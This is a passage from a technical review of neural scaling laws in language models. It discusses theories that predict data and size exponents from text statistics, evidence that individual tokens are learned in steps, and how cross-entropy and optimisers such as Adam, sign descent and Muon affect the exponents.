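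Another difference is that the theory uses squared error, while language models minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true next token. Zhao and Ren show that the excess cross-entropy of a nearly ideal model is approximately a weighted squared error in its raw outputs. The theory's exponents might therefore also apply to cross-entropy late in training, but the approximation gets worse quickly as the predictions move away from the ideal.

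### Predicting the data exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues (ICML 2026) propose a different theory that does not require fitting s. It predicts the data exponent q_n = h/(2c) from two properties of the text, based on the idea that a model trained on more data can use more of the preceding text.

1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance T between them, as T^(−c). To measure it, Cagnetta and colleagues tabulate how often each pair of tokens occurs at distance T and subtract the frequency that chance alone would produce. The largest singular value of this table, which gives the strength of its strongest pattern, is the correlation.
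2. With D training tokens, random sampling adds noise of about 1/√D to the table. A correlation is detectable only if T^(−c) exceeds this noise, so the usable context length T* grows as D^(1/(2c)).
3. A perfect predictor that sees the previous T tokens still has some uncertainty about the next one. This uncertainty exceeds its final floor by an amount proportional to T^(−h).
4. A model that makes good use of T* tokens and ignores the rest therefore has a reducible loss proportional to (T*)^(−h), which is D^(−h/(2c)).

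Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained a separate model for each amount of data and fitted the slope of the resulting losses.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent h | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent c | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
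| Predicted q_n | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured q_n from the eight smallest data sets (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

For TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes 3.4 times as much data. Halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times as much data for TinyStories and about 136 times as much for WikiText. The loss exponents implied by these figures are much smaller than Hoffmann's 0.28, partly because the researchers fitted straight lines to the loss on logarithmic scales without subtracting a floor. In this respect, they are more like Kaplan's 0.095.

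The match is good, but WikiText is a weaker test than TinyStories because its prediction has a wide margin of error. With twelve data-set sizes instead of eight, the measured interval for TinyStories drops to 0.149–0.175 and barely overlaps the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the law to fail once the usable context approaches the model's maximum context length, which may explain the drop.

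A second test uses the whole shape of the learning curves. The theory implies that the loss at context length T starts to improve at a data size proportional to T^(2c), and that its scale is T^(−h). The curves for different context lengths should therefore coincide after rescaling by these two factors. They did for most models, and the match got visibly worse when the researchers moved c outside its margin of error. The exception was a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories. Its curves coincided best with c between 0.6 and 0.7 instead of 0.88, although its overall loss still followed the predicted exponent.

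These experiments were small. The GPT-2-style models had between 98 million and 600 million parameters, and even the largest data sets gave a usable context of only a few tens of tokens. For WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and a different one beyond it, and the researchers used only the first. They estimated h for WikiText from the first three context lengths, because only those losses had clearly settled. Current language models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of more than 100,000, and nobody knows whether the same two power laws continue that far. The theory also makes no prediction for model size or compute.

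### Why shallow networks should fall outside this theory

Step 4 assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. Let the error from imperfect use of that context fall as D^(−δ). The full result is then

q_n = the smaller of δ and h/(2c)

Cagnetta and colleagues estimated δ for the GPT-2-style model on TinyStories at each context length up to 12 tokens. Every estimate was larger than h/(2c), so the length of the usable context was the bottleneck, as the theory requires.

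They expect the opposite for shallow networks, kernel methods and simple tables of word sequences. Each additional token of context multiplies the number of possible inputs, and these learners cannot merge equivalent phrases layer by layer, so δ becomes small and determines the exponent. The evidence is that two-layer networks perform poorly on the random hierarchy model. Nobody appears to have measured δ for a two-layer network on real text.

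Even so, the theory has the same additive structure as the two-layer models. If each further token of context counts as one feature, feature T lowers the loss by an amount proportional to T^(−h−1), so 2s = 1 + h. Feature T becomes available after an amount of data proportional to T^(2c), so τ = 2c. The additive rule (2s−1)/τ then gives an exponent of h/(2c).

The difference lies in τ. For noisy data, the two-layer theory sets τ = 2s, which would be 1.33 for TinyStories, whereas the correlations in the text give 1.76. Distant tokens become usable later than their contribution to the loss would suggest. If τ were 2s, the data exponent would be h/(1 + h), or 0.25 for TinyStories and 0.21 for WikiText. Both values are clearly above the measured intervals. (This comparison is also an original calculation, and it depends on equating features with context lengths, which the two-layer theory does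 not require.)

### From word frequencies to scaling laws

Another route starts from Zipf's law, the observation that the k-th most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) connects it to neural scaling through two other laws. Heaps' law states that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of the text's length. Hilberg's hypothesis states that the total information in a text of t tokens has one part that grows in proportion to t and another that grows more slowly, as t^β′ with β′ below 1.

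A toy source of text called the Santa Fe process shows how the laws are related. Each token consists of a fact's number and one bit giving its content. Each fact's bit is chosen at random once and never changes, so it is unpredictable the first time the fact appears and certain from then on. Suppose fact k appears with frequency proportional to k^(−z), where z is above 1.

After t tokens, a learner has seen about t^(1/z) distinct facts (Heaps' law), each of which has added one bit of information (Hilberg's hypothesis, with β′ = 1/z). The chance that the next token concerns a new fact falls as t^(−(1−1/z)), so the data exponent is 1 − 1/z. The parity tasks with z = 2s have the same data exponent and the same size exponent, z − 1.

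Measured with a text-compression program, β′ is about 0.8 across many languages, which corresponds to z = 1.25. The predicted exponents are then 0.20 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Dębowski finds that Kaplan's exponents, 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters, are considerably smaller. But the theory describes the loss above the floor, so Hoffmann's exponents are the fairer comparison, and these are larger than predicted.

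For more general sources of text, Dębowski proves only a lower limit on the loss. If his assumptions about model size and compute hold, the exponents can be at most 1 − β′ for data and (1 − β′)/β′ for parameters, again 0.20 and 0.25. The data exponent is limited because even a perfect learner cannot know more about the next passage than it can infer from the t tokens it has seen. In the notation of Cagnetta and colleagues, 1 − β′ is h, so their exponent h/(2c) is within the limit whenever c is at least 1/2.

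Most fits with Hoffmann's formula exceed these limits, but the coupled fits of Videau and colleagues stay within them. Either β′ is lower for the text that language models train on, or the additive formula overstates the exponents by placing the floor too high. Dębowski's limit is also not directly comparable with language-model losses, because it applies to the least favourable test passage and the losses are averages.

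The step from word frequencies to information is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes that language consists of references to facts, none of which follows from the others. Dębowski presents the Santa Fe process as an abstraction and leaves a less restrictive derivation to future work.

### Independent measurements of s, α and β

Nobody appears to have measured s for language as the two-layer theory defines it, from the decay of individual feature strengths. The nearest substitutes are derived from entropy. Hilberg's hypothesis with β′ = 0.8 gives s = 0.63, and the entropy exponents of Cagnetta and colleagues give s = 0.66 for TinyStories and 0.63 for WikiText. The parameter exponent of 0.34 requires s = 0.67.

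These values are less close than they look, because a small change in s has a large effect on the predicted benefit of width. Since s = (1 + q_m)/2, width exponents between 0.2 and 0.4 all correspond to an s between 0.6 and 0.7. Raising s from 0.63 to 0.67 raises the width exponent from 0.26 to 0.34, which cuts the growth in width needed to halve the loss from about 14-fold to about 8-fold. The substitutes also describe different things, facts in one case and distances between tokens in the other.

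The capacity and source exponents α and β would be easier to measure. Bordelon and colleagues measured them for images from the kernel of an untrained network, and the same method should work for a transformer and a sample of text, although nobody seems to have tried it. The scaling-law fits imply values that such a measurement could check. Bordelon and colleagues' feature-learning theory requires β = 0.23 and α = 1.5 to produce a parameter exponent of 0.35 and a data exponent of 0.37. With fixed features, the same exponents would require β = 0.37 and α = 0.95, which is below the theory's minimum of 1. Hoffmann's original fit, with a parameter exponent of 0.34 and a data exponent of 0.28, would allow fixed features with α = 1.2.

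## Do language models learn features one at a time, strongest first?

Language models learn features one at a time, strongest first, only in part. The loss on many individual tokens plateaus and then drops, and models tend to learn common tokens before rare ones. But some skills build on others and some interfere with each other, and the two-layer theory leaves out both effects. Nobody appears to have measured feature strengths in a language model well enough to check the predicted order. An additive model can match a measured exponent even if its mechanism is wrong, so the mechanism needs a separate test.

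### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an additive model of language before theorists had proved one for two-layer networks. They assume that predicting text takes many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used quanta first. The k-th quantum helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^(−2s). (The paper writes 2s as α + 1.)

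If every quantum takes the same number of parameters and the same number of relevant examples to learn, the exponents are 2s − 1 for model size and (2s−1)/(2s) for data and training time. These are also the exponents of the parity tasks that Michaud and colleagues designed to test their model and that Nam and colleagues later solved.

The test was a partial success. On 500 parity skills with s = 0.7, the loss of a network with one hidden layer dropped suddenly on each skill and fell smoothly overall. But the time exponent was about 0.45, while the model predicts 0.29. One reason is that the learning time grew as the skill's frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1, so the network learned rare skills sooner than expected. With this correction, the additive rule predicts 0.35. The limited number of skills probably explains much of the remaining gap, because the loss falls faster as fewer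 skills remain to be learned. Between the tenth skill and the hundredth, the remaining loss falls with an average exponent of about 0.6 in the number of skills learned, instead of 0.4.

### Looking for quanta in Pythia

Text does not come labelled with skills, so Michaud and colleagues searched for them in Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released with checkpoints from throughout training. Their method assumes that if a model uses the same internal mechanism for two predictions, training on either would change the same weights.

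1. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model (19 million parameters, without embeddings) predicts confidently, leaving out those it could get by copying an earlier phrase.
2. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights.
3. They grouped tokens whose gradients point in similar directions.
4. They ranked the groups by size and measured how quickly the size falls with rank.

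Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing tokens that continue a numerical sequence. Group size fell with rank, with an exponent of 1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. The Pythia models' loss falls with model size with an exponent of 0.083, so the theory predicts a group-size exponent of 1.083. Michaud and colleagues estimate an error of 0.2 or more in their measured exponent and describe the agreement as rough.

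The agreement is even weaker than that suggests. The exponent of 0.083 describes the whole loss, whereas the theory is about the part above the floor. With Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34, the predicted slope would be 1.34, which is also within the error. A slope between 1.04 and 1.44 allows any size exponent from 0.04 to 0.44, a range that covers both Kaplan's value and Hoffmann's. When Michaud and colleagues applied the method to parity skills with a true slope of 1.4, it gave about 1.1. The sample also contains only skills that a very small model has already learned, while the scaling exponent depends on the skills that larger models add. (Converted to a strength exponent, the slope gives s = 0.62. This is close to the 0.63 to 0.66 derived from the entropy of text, but the error is at least 0.1.)

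Loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, whereas loss on each parity skill improved at one. Michaud and colleagues explain this by assuming that most predictions draw on several quanta. They concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation, and that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

Tokens whose loss falls in several stages are a problem for the parity version of the additive model, but not for the teacher-student version. In Ren and colleagues' setup, every teacher neuron contributes to every label, so the loss on a single example changes whenever the student learns any feature. Their theory therefore predicts that the student learns each feature suddenly, but not that the loss on each example falls in a single step.

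### Following single tokens through training

In the much larger experiments of *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded the losses of individual tokens while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. They fitted each token's loss curve with a sigmoid, an S-shaped step, and called its midpoint the learning time. Each token's loss dropped at about the same time in three separate runs, so the timing depends more on the token than on chance. The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later.

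From these learning times and one average step shape, Wang and colleagues closely reconstructed the slope of the total loss curve. The reconstruction also worked when they varied the amount of data (50 runs) or the model size (60 models with up to about 6 billion parameters). This is good evidence that the power law in total loss does not come from each token's loss falling as a power law.

This is weaker evidence about where the power law comes from. If the steps are short and similar in height, the slope of the total loss at any moment is proportional to the number of tokens whose loss is dropping, so the learning times must follow a power law whenever the total loss does. Fitting one sigmoid per token also picks out the main drop and treats smaller ones as noise, which may be why these curves look more step-like than Pythia's.

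Wang and colleagues went further by changing the data in two experiments. In the first, they trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common. It learned the short expressions first, and its total loss fell almost in a straight line, with no clear power law. In the second, they gave extra weight to texts containing many tokens that a language model was about to learn, and its validation loss fell 11 per cent faster. The distribution of learning times can therefore shape the loss curve, at least in these cases.

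The models learned in roughly the order the additive model would suggest. They learned common tokens before rare ones on average, and books and ordinary web text before mathematics, with code last. They also learned tokens that require a longer context later, as the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues implies. But the two-layer theory predicts that learning time is inversely proportional to a feature's strength. A token's frequency is not the strength of a feature, and a general tendency to learn common tokens earlier is a much weaker finding than inverse proportionality.

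The shape of the steps seems to contradict the theory. In the solvable additive models, a feature that takes ten times as long to appear also takes ten times as long to rise, because one rate controls both. The steps should then line up when the time axis is stretched, but Wang and colleagues found that they nearly line up when it is only shifted. Code tokens had the latest average learning time, so the theory predicts more gradual steps for them, but their steps were about 14 per cent sharper than the overall median. One possible reason is that the model can't learn a late token until it has some other skill, and then learns it quickly.

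### Skills that depend on each other

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested for such dependencies directly. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints each. They counted a task as learned once accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

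The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. They learned copying first, then many simple string operations, and learned multistep arithmetic late. They mostly learned composite tasks after their components. However, the order was consistent only when Liu and colleagues used a fixed accuracy threshold for every model, not when they used a given fraction of each model's own best accuracy. Part of the shared order may therefore reflect how well models eventually do on each task rather than when they learn it.

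Smaller models trained on artificial tasks also learn in a fixed order. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports the same sequence of loss drops across random seeds, with models learning to copy facts before they learn to use algebraic rules such as associativity.

Dependencies between features affect the exponents. If a network can learn a strong feature only after several weaker ones, the feature's own strength no longer determines its learning time, and the additive model's formulas for τ fail.

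Skills can also interfere with one another. In *indirect object identification*, a model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to choose Mary over John. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that a 160-million-parameter Pythia model's accuracy on this task fell below chance early in training and then recovered. Over the same period, the model's average loss on ordinary text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.80 at step 5,000. Accuracy would fall this way if the model learned to copy names before it learned to suppress the repeated one. In the theory of Ren and colleagues, by contrast, learning a feature removes its contribution to the error without affecting the other features.

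Some skills are hard to see in any token's loss. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split each change in loss into contributions from movement along different directions in weight space, then grouped tokens with similar curves along each direction. In a small transformer trained to add three-digit numbers, grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but not the skill of carrying a one. At most about half the tokens in any group involved a carry. When they grouped tokens by the curves for each direction instead, 97 per cent of the tokens in one group involved a carry.

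In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the ordinary curves showed sudden improvements only very early, while the split curves showed later ones for particular grammatical constructions. This method is closer to the two-layer theory than token curves are, because it looks for steps along directions in the weights. But Kangaslahti and colleagues kept only the directions along which the average loss fell, and the tokens that improved along them. The model's real loss is the sum over all directions, so a change along one direction can partly cancel a jump along another. The results show that smooth curves can hide steps, but they don't establish that the whole curve is made up of steps.

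### Could the jumps come from the metric?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden gains in ability come from how researchers score the answers. If a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, raising a model's accuracy on each token from 80 to 95 per cent raises its score from about 11 to 60 per cent. This makes a gradual improvement look like a jump that would not appear if the score gave partial credit.

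This objection applies to the order of tasks that Liu and colleagues found, since they scored exact matches. Under that scoring, a composite task scores lower than its components even if the model does not learn the tasks in sequence. If the model succeeds on each of two components 85 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it succeeds on both only 72 per cent of the time. The composite task therefore crosses a fixed accuracy threshold later.

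The objection is much weaker for the loss curves of single tokens. Each token's loss varies continuously with the probability the model assigns to it and does not depend on whether the model predicts other tokens correctly, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain a long plateau followed by a drop.

The two-layer theory contains no true discontinuities, because a neuron starts turning towards its feature long before the loss drops. A finer metric that revealed gradual progress would therefore not refute the theory. Testing this in a language model would require knowing the feature's direction and measuring the neuron's overlap with it. Researchers can do this in teacher-student experiments, but not yet for most of what a language model learns.

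### Are language models in the feature-learning regime?

Language models almost certainly learn features in the weaker sense that Bordelon and colleagues use, which is that the models' kernels change during training. Tracking the neural tangent kernel of a large model directly takes a lot of computation, so much of the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from the spectrum of a layer's activities, meaning how their variance is spread over directions. Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, showed for a wide two-layer linear network that the spectrum's exponent barely changes in the lazy regime but changes a lot when the network learns features. They cite measurements in which the spectra of large language models change during training.

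The long plateaus before the drop also suggest that the features are changing, because with fixed features and a constant learning rate, the error in each kernel mode falls fastest at the very start. This is only suggestive, because one token's prediction mixes many modes, whose contributions can cancel early on.

Very wide networks can still learn features if their training settings scale correctly with width. The *maximal-update parametrisation*, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, adjusts initial weights and learning rates to the width so that the change in each layer's features doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. For a two-layer network, it amounts to dividing the output by the width. Some language-model developers use it because the best learning rate stays nearly the same across widths, so they can tune it on a small model.

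In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues compared such networks at different widths. Early in training, wide networks of different widths had nearly the same loss curves and made nearly the same predictions on individual inputs. This lasted throughout training on the CIFAR-5M images, but on language modelling and other harder tasks the narrower networks gradually did worse than the wider ones.

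This pattern fits a theory in which all widths follow a common curve until the narrower networks reach their limit. Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks did not make up for the missing width, so random variation between initialisations did not fully explain the gap. A narrow student that lacks the capacity for the weaker features would have the same kind of deficit. But the result would also fit a theory without discrete features, because it compares networks of different widths and does not establish the order in which they learn.

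The stronger sense of feature learning, in which each neuron aligns with one feature, describes language models poorly. Many of their neurons respond to several unrelated features, and a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

### Can s be read off a trained model?

The spectrum of a model's internal activities often follows a power law, but its exponent may not equal s, because it can also depend on the inputs. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues showed that s can be recovered from the eigenvalues of the weights in their quadratic model, where the inputs vary equally in all directions. Nakamuta and Teramae instead used inputs whose variances fall as k^(−α), and found that the spectrum of the activities depends on both s and α.

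In their model, the spectrum starts with exponent α, which depends only on the inputs. While the network is learning a feature, the exponent near that feature can rise towards 3α + 2s. It then settles at α + s if both layers have changed substantially, or at α + 2s if most of the learning took place in the first layer. (They write 2s as β.) Features that are too weak keep the exponent α even after training. If α is 1.2, a measured exponent of 2.0 could therefore mean that s is either 0.8 or 0.4, and an exponent of 1.2 would give no information about s. Nonlinear networks showed similar changes in simulations, so the same ambiguity is likely in practice.

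The other candidate is the frequency of features found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers interpret each direction as a feature and can count how often it is active. In the quantization model, these frequencies would fall as k^(−2s) if each direction were one quantum.

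That condition is doubtful because autoencoders can split one feature into several directions and still score well, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Splitting could badly distort the frequencies. For example, if an autoencoder split each feature into a number of directions proportional to its frequency, and these were active equally often, all directions would have the same frequency and the power law would disappear. The problem is worse for features that vary continuously, such as a date, because more and more directions can each cover a small part of the range. Shi and colleagues also report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score almost as well on several common tests as fully trained ones. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the directions belong to the model.

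The additive theory requires the total reduction in loss from each feature. Even perfect frequencies would not provide this, because a common feature may improve each prediction only slightly and a rare one may improve it a lot. Removing one feature at a time and recording how much the average loss rises would give a closer estimate. If the features were separate, these increases would fall as k^(−2s), and s could be estimated without the scaling curve. If features depend on each other, the increases would count shared contributions more than once, so this method too would need a reliable list of features and their dependencies.

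## What changes with the loss function and optimisers that language models use?

The two-layer theories assume squared error and plain SGD. Language models train with softmax cross-entropy and with optimisers such as Adam or Muon, which rescale the gradient before each step. The models solved so far all keep the features fixed. In these models, cross-entropy makes each learning step more gradual but mostly does not change the exponents, while a better optimiser can greatly raise the exponent for training time but raises the data exponent only on some tasks. Experiments on language models have not been precise enough to show whether the optimiser changes the exponent or only the constant.

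### How cross-entropy changes a learning step

A language model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. If the correct token is certain, its predicted probability p can approach 1 only as its logit grows without limit, so the weights never converge under cross-entropy (−log p), whereas they approach finite values under squared error.

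Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, worked out what this does to scaling. Each input belongs to one of K classes and consists of that class's own direction plus a little noise. Class k appears with a frequency π_k proportional to k^(−2s). (The paper writes 2s as α.) The model is a single softmax layer on fixed inputs, so it learns no features. Without noise and for large K, the probability of the correct class follows

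dp/dt = π_k p (1 − p)², starting from p = 1/K

The equation for parity tasks has the same form, with one factor of 1 − R instead of two. In both, the waiting time is inversely proportional to the frequency, so the model learns common classes first. The extra factor in the equation for p slows the end of each step. With 2,048 classes, p reaches 5 per cent at time 4.7/π_k, 50 per cent at 8.6/π_k and 95 per cent at 29.6/π_k. The rise takes five times as long as the wait before it, whereas for the degree-four neurons of Ren and colleagues it takes about 1 per cent as long.

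The loss on a single class has no true plateau either. It falls linearly from the start, at a rate of π_k, and later as 1/(π_k t). (On a logarithmic time axis, the linear part looks flat until shortly before the drop.) The total loss therefore shows no staircase, even early in training.

### The exponents under cross-entropy

The model learns class k at about time (log K)/π_k, which grows as k^(2s), so the additive rule (2s−1)/τ gives a time exponent of (2s−1)/(2s). Unlike in the additive model, classes already learned still add to the loss, by π_k × 1/(π_k t) = 1/t each. Their total scales with the same power of t as the loss from the unlearned classes, but with a smaller constant.

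To limit the model's size, Tsiolis and colleagues keep only the input directions of the m most frequent classes, which gives a size exponent of 2s − 1 and a compute exponent of (2s−1)/(2s+1). All three exponents match those for the parity tasks, and for s = 0.8 they are 0.375, 0.6 and 0.23. With softmax outputs and squared error, the model also learns the classes in order of frequency, but every stage takes longer. Once it has learned all the classes, the loss falls as t^(−1/2), compared with 1/t under cross-entropy.

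The scaling law for model size is the least natural part of the result, because restricting the model to the directions of the most frequent classes builds in the power law. Theories of squared error usually represent a smaller model by giving it fewer random mixtures of the inputs. That would hardly limit the model here, because a number of random directions proportional to log K is enough to keep the K classes apart.

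The power law also requires 2s to exceed 1. Word frequencies in text roughly follow Zipf's law, which corresponds to 2s = 1. The loss then falls by a constant amount for every tenfold increase in training time, so this model would not give a power law if the classes were simply words.

Tsiolis and colleagues proved that online SGD follows the same curve when time is measured as the step size multiplied by the number of samples. The proof requires smaller steps for longer runs, so it does not determine the data exponent when the step size is chosen to suit the length of the run. It also covers only times up to about 1/σ, where σ is the size of the noise. With 2,048 classes, σ must be below roughly 0.1 for the power law to begin within that time.

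### Uncertain answers and the choice of error measure

Most next tokens are uncertain even for an ideal predictor. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Scaling Laws for Sketched Multiclass Softmax Regression*, studied this case with a small, fixed number of classes. A teacher assigns probabilities to the classes and the labels are random draws from them. The student sees m random mixtures of the inputs, which serve as its fixed features, and runs full-batch gradient descent on n examples. In the notation of capacity α and source β, with β below 1, the reducible cross-entropy is

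L ≈ t^(−β) + m^(−αβ) + k*/n

where k* is the number of directions learned so far, the smaller of m and t^(1/α). The first two terms are the same as for squared error with fixed features, because the best logits are now finite and Zhao and Ren's squared-error approximation holds close to them. With the best choice of m and t, the loss falls as n^(−αβ/(αβ+1)). Since s = (αβ + 1)/2, this exponent equals (2s−1)/(2s), the value that the two-layer theories give for noisy labels.

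But the exponent depends on what one measures. Chen and colleagues compared the reducible cross-entropy with the excess error rate, which is how much more often the student's top choice is wrong than the teacher's, and the disagreement rate, which is how often their top choices differ. The excess error rate has the same exponent as the reducible cross-entropy, while the disagreement rate has half that exponent.

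Suppose the student's logits are off by a small amount δ. The student's top class can differ from the teacher's only on inputs where the teacher's two highest logits are within about δ of each other, and the share of such inputs is proportional to δ. On those inputs the teacher gives the two classes nearly equal probability, so choosing the other class raises the chance of error by only about δ. The excess error rate is therefore proportional to δ², as is the excess cross-entropy.

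For a simulation with three classes, α = 1.5 and αβ = 0.8, the theory predicts data exponents of 0.44 for the first two measures and 0.22 for disagreement. The fitted values were 0.42, 0.43 and 0.21. At the predicted exponents, halving the cross-entropy excess takes about 5 times as much data, and halving the disagreement takes about 23 times as much. A scaling exponent for "how often the model picks the ideal token" is therefore not comparable with one for loss.

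### Why rare words slow gradient descent

Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so weights with small gradients still move at a reasonable speed. Sign descent is a simplified version that moves every weight by the same amount, using only the gradient's sign to choose the direction. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) compares sign descent with gradient descent on a model that predicts the next word from the current word alone. The model is a table with one row for each current word and one column for each next word. It has no features to learn, and its loss is squared error, which keeps the mathematics solvable.

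Under Zipf's law, the k-th most common of d words has a frequency proportional to 1/k. Gradient descent corrects each word's row of weights at a speed proportional to the word's frequency, so row k takes about k steps. Words 10 to 100 account for as much of the loss as words 100 to 1,000, and so on down the list, so after t steps gradient descent has removed a share of about log t/log d of the loss. Reducing the loss to a fraction ε of its initial value takes about ½d^(1−ε) steps. For 32,000 words and ε = 0.1, that is about 5,700 steps, and a vocabulary ten times as large takes about eight times as many.

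Sign descent corrects rare and common rows at the same speed, but each entry overshoots its target and then jumps back and forth, which leaves an error of about half a step. To reach the largest entries within T steps, the step size must be proportional to 1/T. Each row has d entries, so the leftover squared error is proportional to d/T², and T has to grow as the square root of d. Sign descent therefore also slows as the vocabulary grows, but far less. In the same example it needs about 210 steps, and 3.2 times as many when the vocabulary is ten times as large.

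Both predictions came close to the measured curves for a 32,000-token vocabulary on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Sign descent's advantage depends on the heavy tail of token frequencies. If frequencies fall as 1/k², gradient descent needs no extra steps for a larger vocabulary, while the number of steps sign descent needs still grows as √d.

Muon also equalises learning speeds, but it does so by setting all the singular values of a weight matrix's gradient, the strengths of its separate directions, to the same size. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed it in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, using a softmax layer that stores facts, with cross-entropy, noisy labels and fixed embeddings. Each fact contributes one direction to the gradient, with a strength proportional to its frequency, so Muon learns common and rare facts equally fast. If frequencies fall as k^(−2s), gradient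 descent has a time exponent of at most (2s−1)/(2s), which is 0.375 for s = 0.8, while Muon's exponent is 2, apart from logarithmic factors. Sign descent could match Muon only if each fact had its own coordinate, as each word does in the bigram table.

### Does the advantage survive noisy gradients?

Both analyses use exact gradients. Real training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, so the number of examples can limit progress regardless of the optimiser.

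*When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds this noise to regression with squared error, noisy labels and fixed features. When noise dominates a gradient, the gradient's sign is nearly random, and its average is proportional to the true gradient divided by the size of the noise. In mode k, the true gradient is proportional to the eigenvalue λ_k and the noise to √λ_k, so the network learns the mode at a speed proportional to √λ_k instead of λ_k. The time to learn mode k therefore grows as k^(α/2) instead of k^α, which doubles the time exponent from β to 2β. However, noise from earlier steps fades more slowly.

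With the learning-rate schedule tuned to the amount of data, the data exponents are

SGD: the smaller of β and αβ/(αβ+1)

SignSGD: the smaller of 2β and αβ/(αβ+1)

The shared expression αβ/(αβ+1) is the best rate any method can guarantee for noisy labels in this setting. SignSGD therefore has a better exponent only when β is below 1 − 1/α. With the values measured for CIFAR images, α = 2 and β = 0.075, SignSGD raises the exponent from 0.075 to 0.13, so halving the loss takes about 200 times the data instead of 10,000 times. With α = 1.5 and β = 0.5, both methods have an exponent of 0.43, but SignSGD still has a practical advantage because it can use much larger batches without wasting data. For a billion examples, ignoring constants, the largest efficient batch is about 140,000 examples for SignSGD and 19 for SGD.

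*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (Lee, Basil and colleagues, 2026) finds that the optimiser doesn't affect the data exponent in a single softmax layer with fixed inputs, where each input always has the same answer. In this setting, the loss falls with an exponent near 1/3 even if the data contain no power law. Part of the loss comes from weights that are still too small to give confident predictions, and part from weights that point in slightly wrong directions. Larger steps reduce the first part but increase the second.

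Under SGD, the confidence and direction parts both fall with an exponent of about 1/3 during a run. Under Adam, the exponents are 0.48 for confidence and 0.08 for direction, so the loss curve bends. But when Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each amount of data, the best loss fell with an exponent of 0.341 for both optimisers. Five other optimisers, including Muon, gave nearly the same exponent, though one, a form of sign descent, did so only when the batch size was also tuned. Learning-rate schedules lowered the loss by 30 to 60 per cent without changing the exponent, as long as the peak rate stayed within a realistic range.

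These papers seem to conflict mostly because they measure different exponents. With exact gradients, training is slow only because some directions are learned more slowly than others, and an optimiser can correct this. When gradients are noisy and the settings are tuned, the information in the data sets the same limit for every optimiser.

It is more doubtful that an optimiser can change the size exponent. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) trained the output weights of networks with random fixed features. For inputs whose variances fall as k^(−2), the size exponent was 0.12 with gradient descent and 0.31 with a method that fully corrects for differences in how fast each direction is learned. They interpret this as a real change in how loss depends on size. But they stopped gradient descent after 2,000 steps at every size, while the other method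 solved for the best weights directly. Unfinished training could explain the difference, since large networks have more slow directions left to learn. Their stand-in for Adam reached 0.16, which is within the error of the gradient-descent value.

### What language-model experiments have found

Language models learn features, so experiments on them test feature learning, the loss function and the optimiser together. Early work concentrated on how to tune an optimiser at different model sizes, because a badly tuned baseline makes competing optimisers look better than they are. For example, *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett et al., 2024) showed that settings found on small models can carry over to large ones under several ways of scaling a network's weights and learning rates. With the Muon optimiser, more attention turned to whether a better optimiser changes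 the scaling exponent of the loss.

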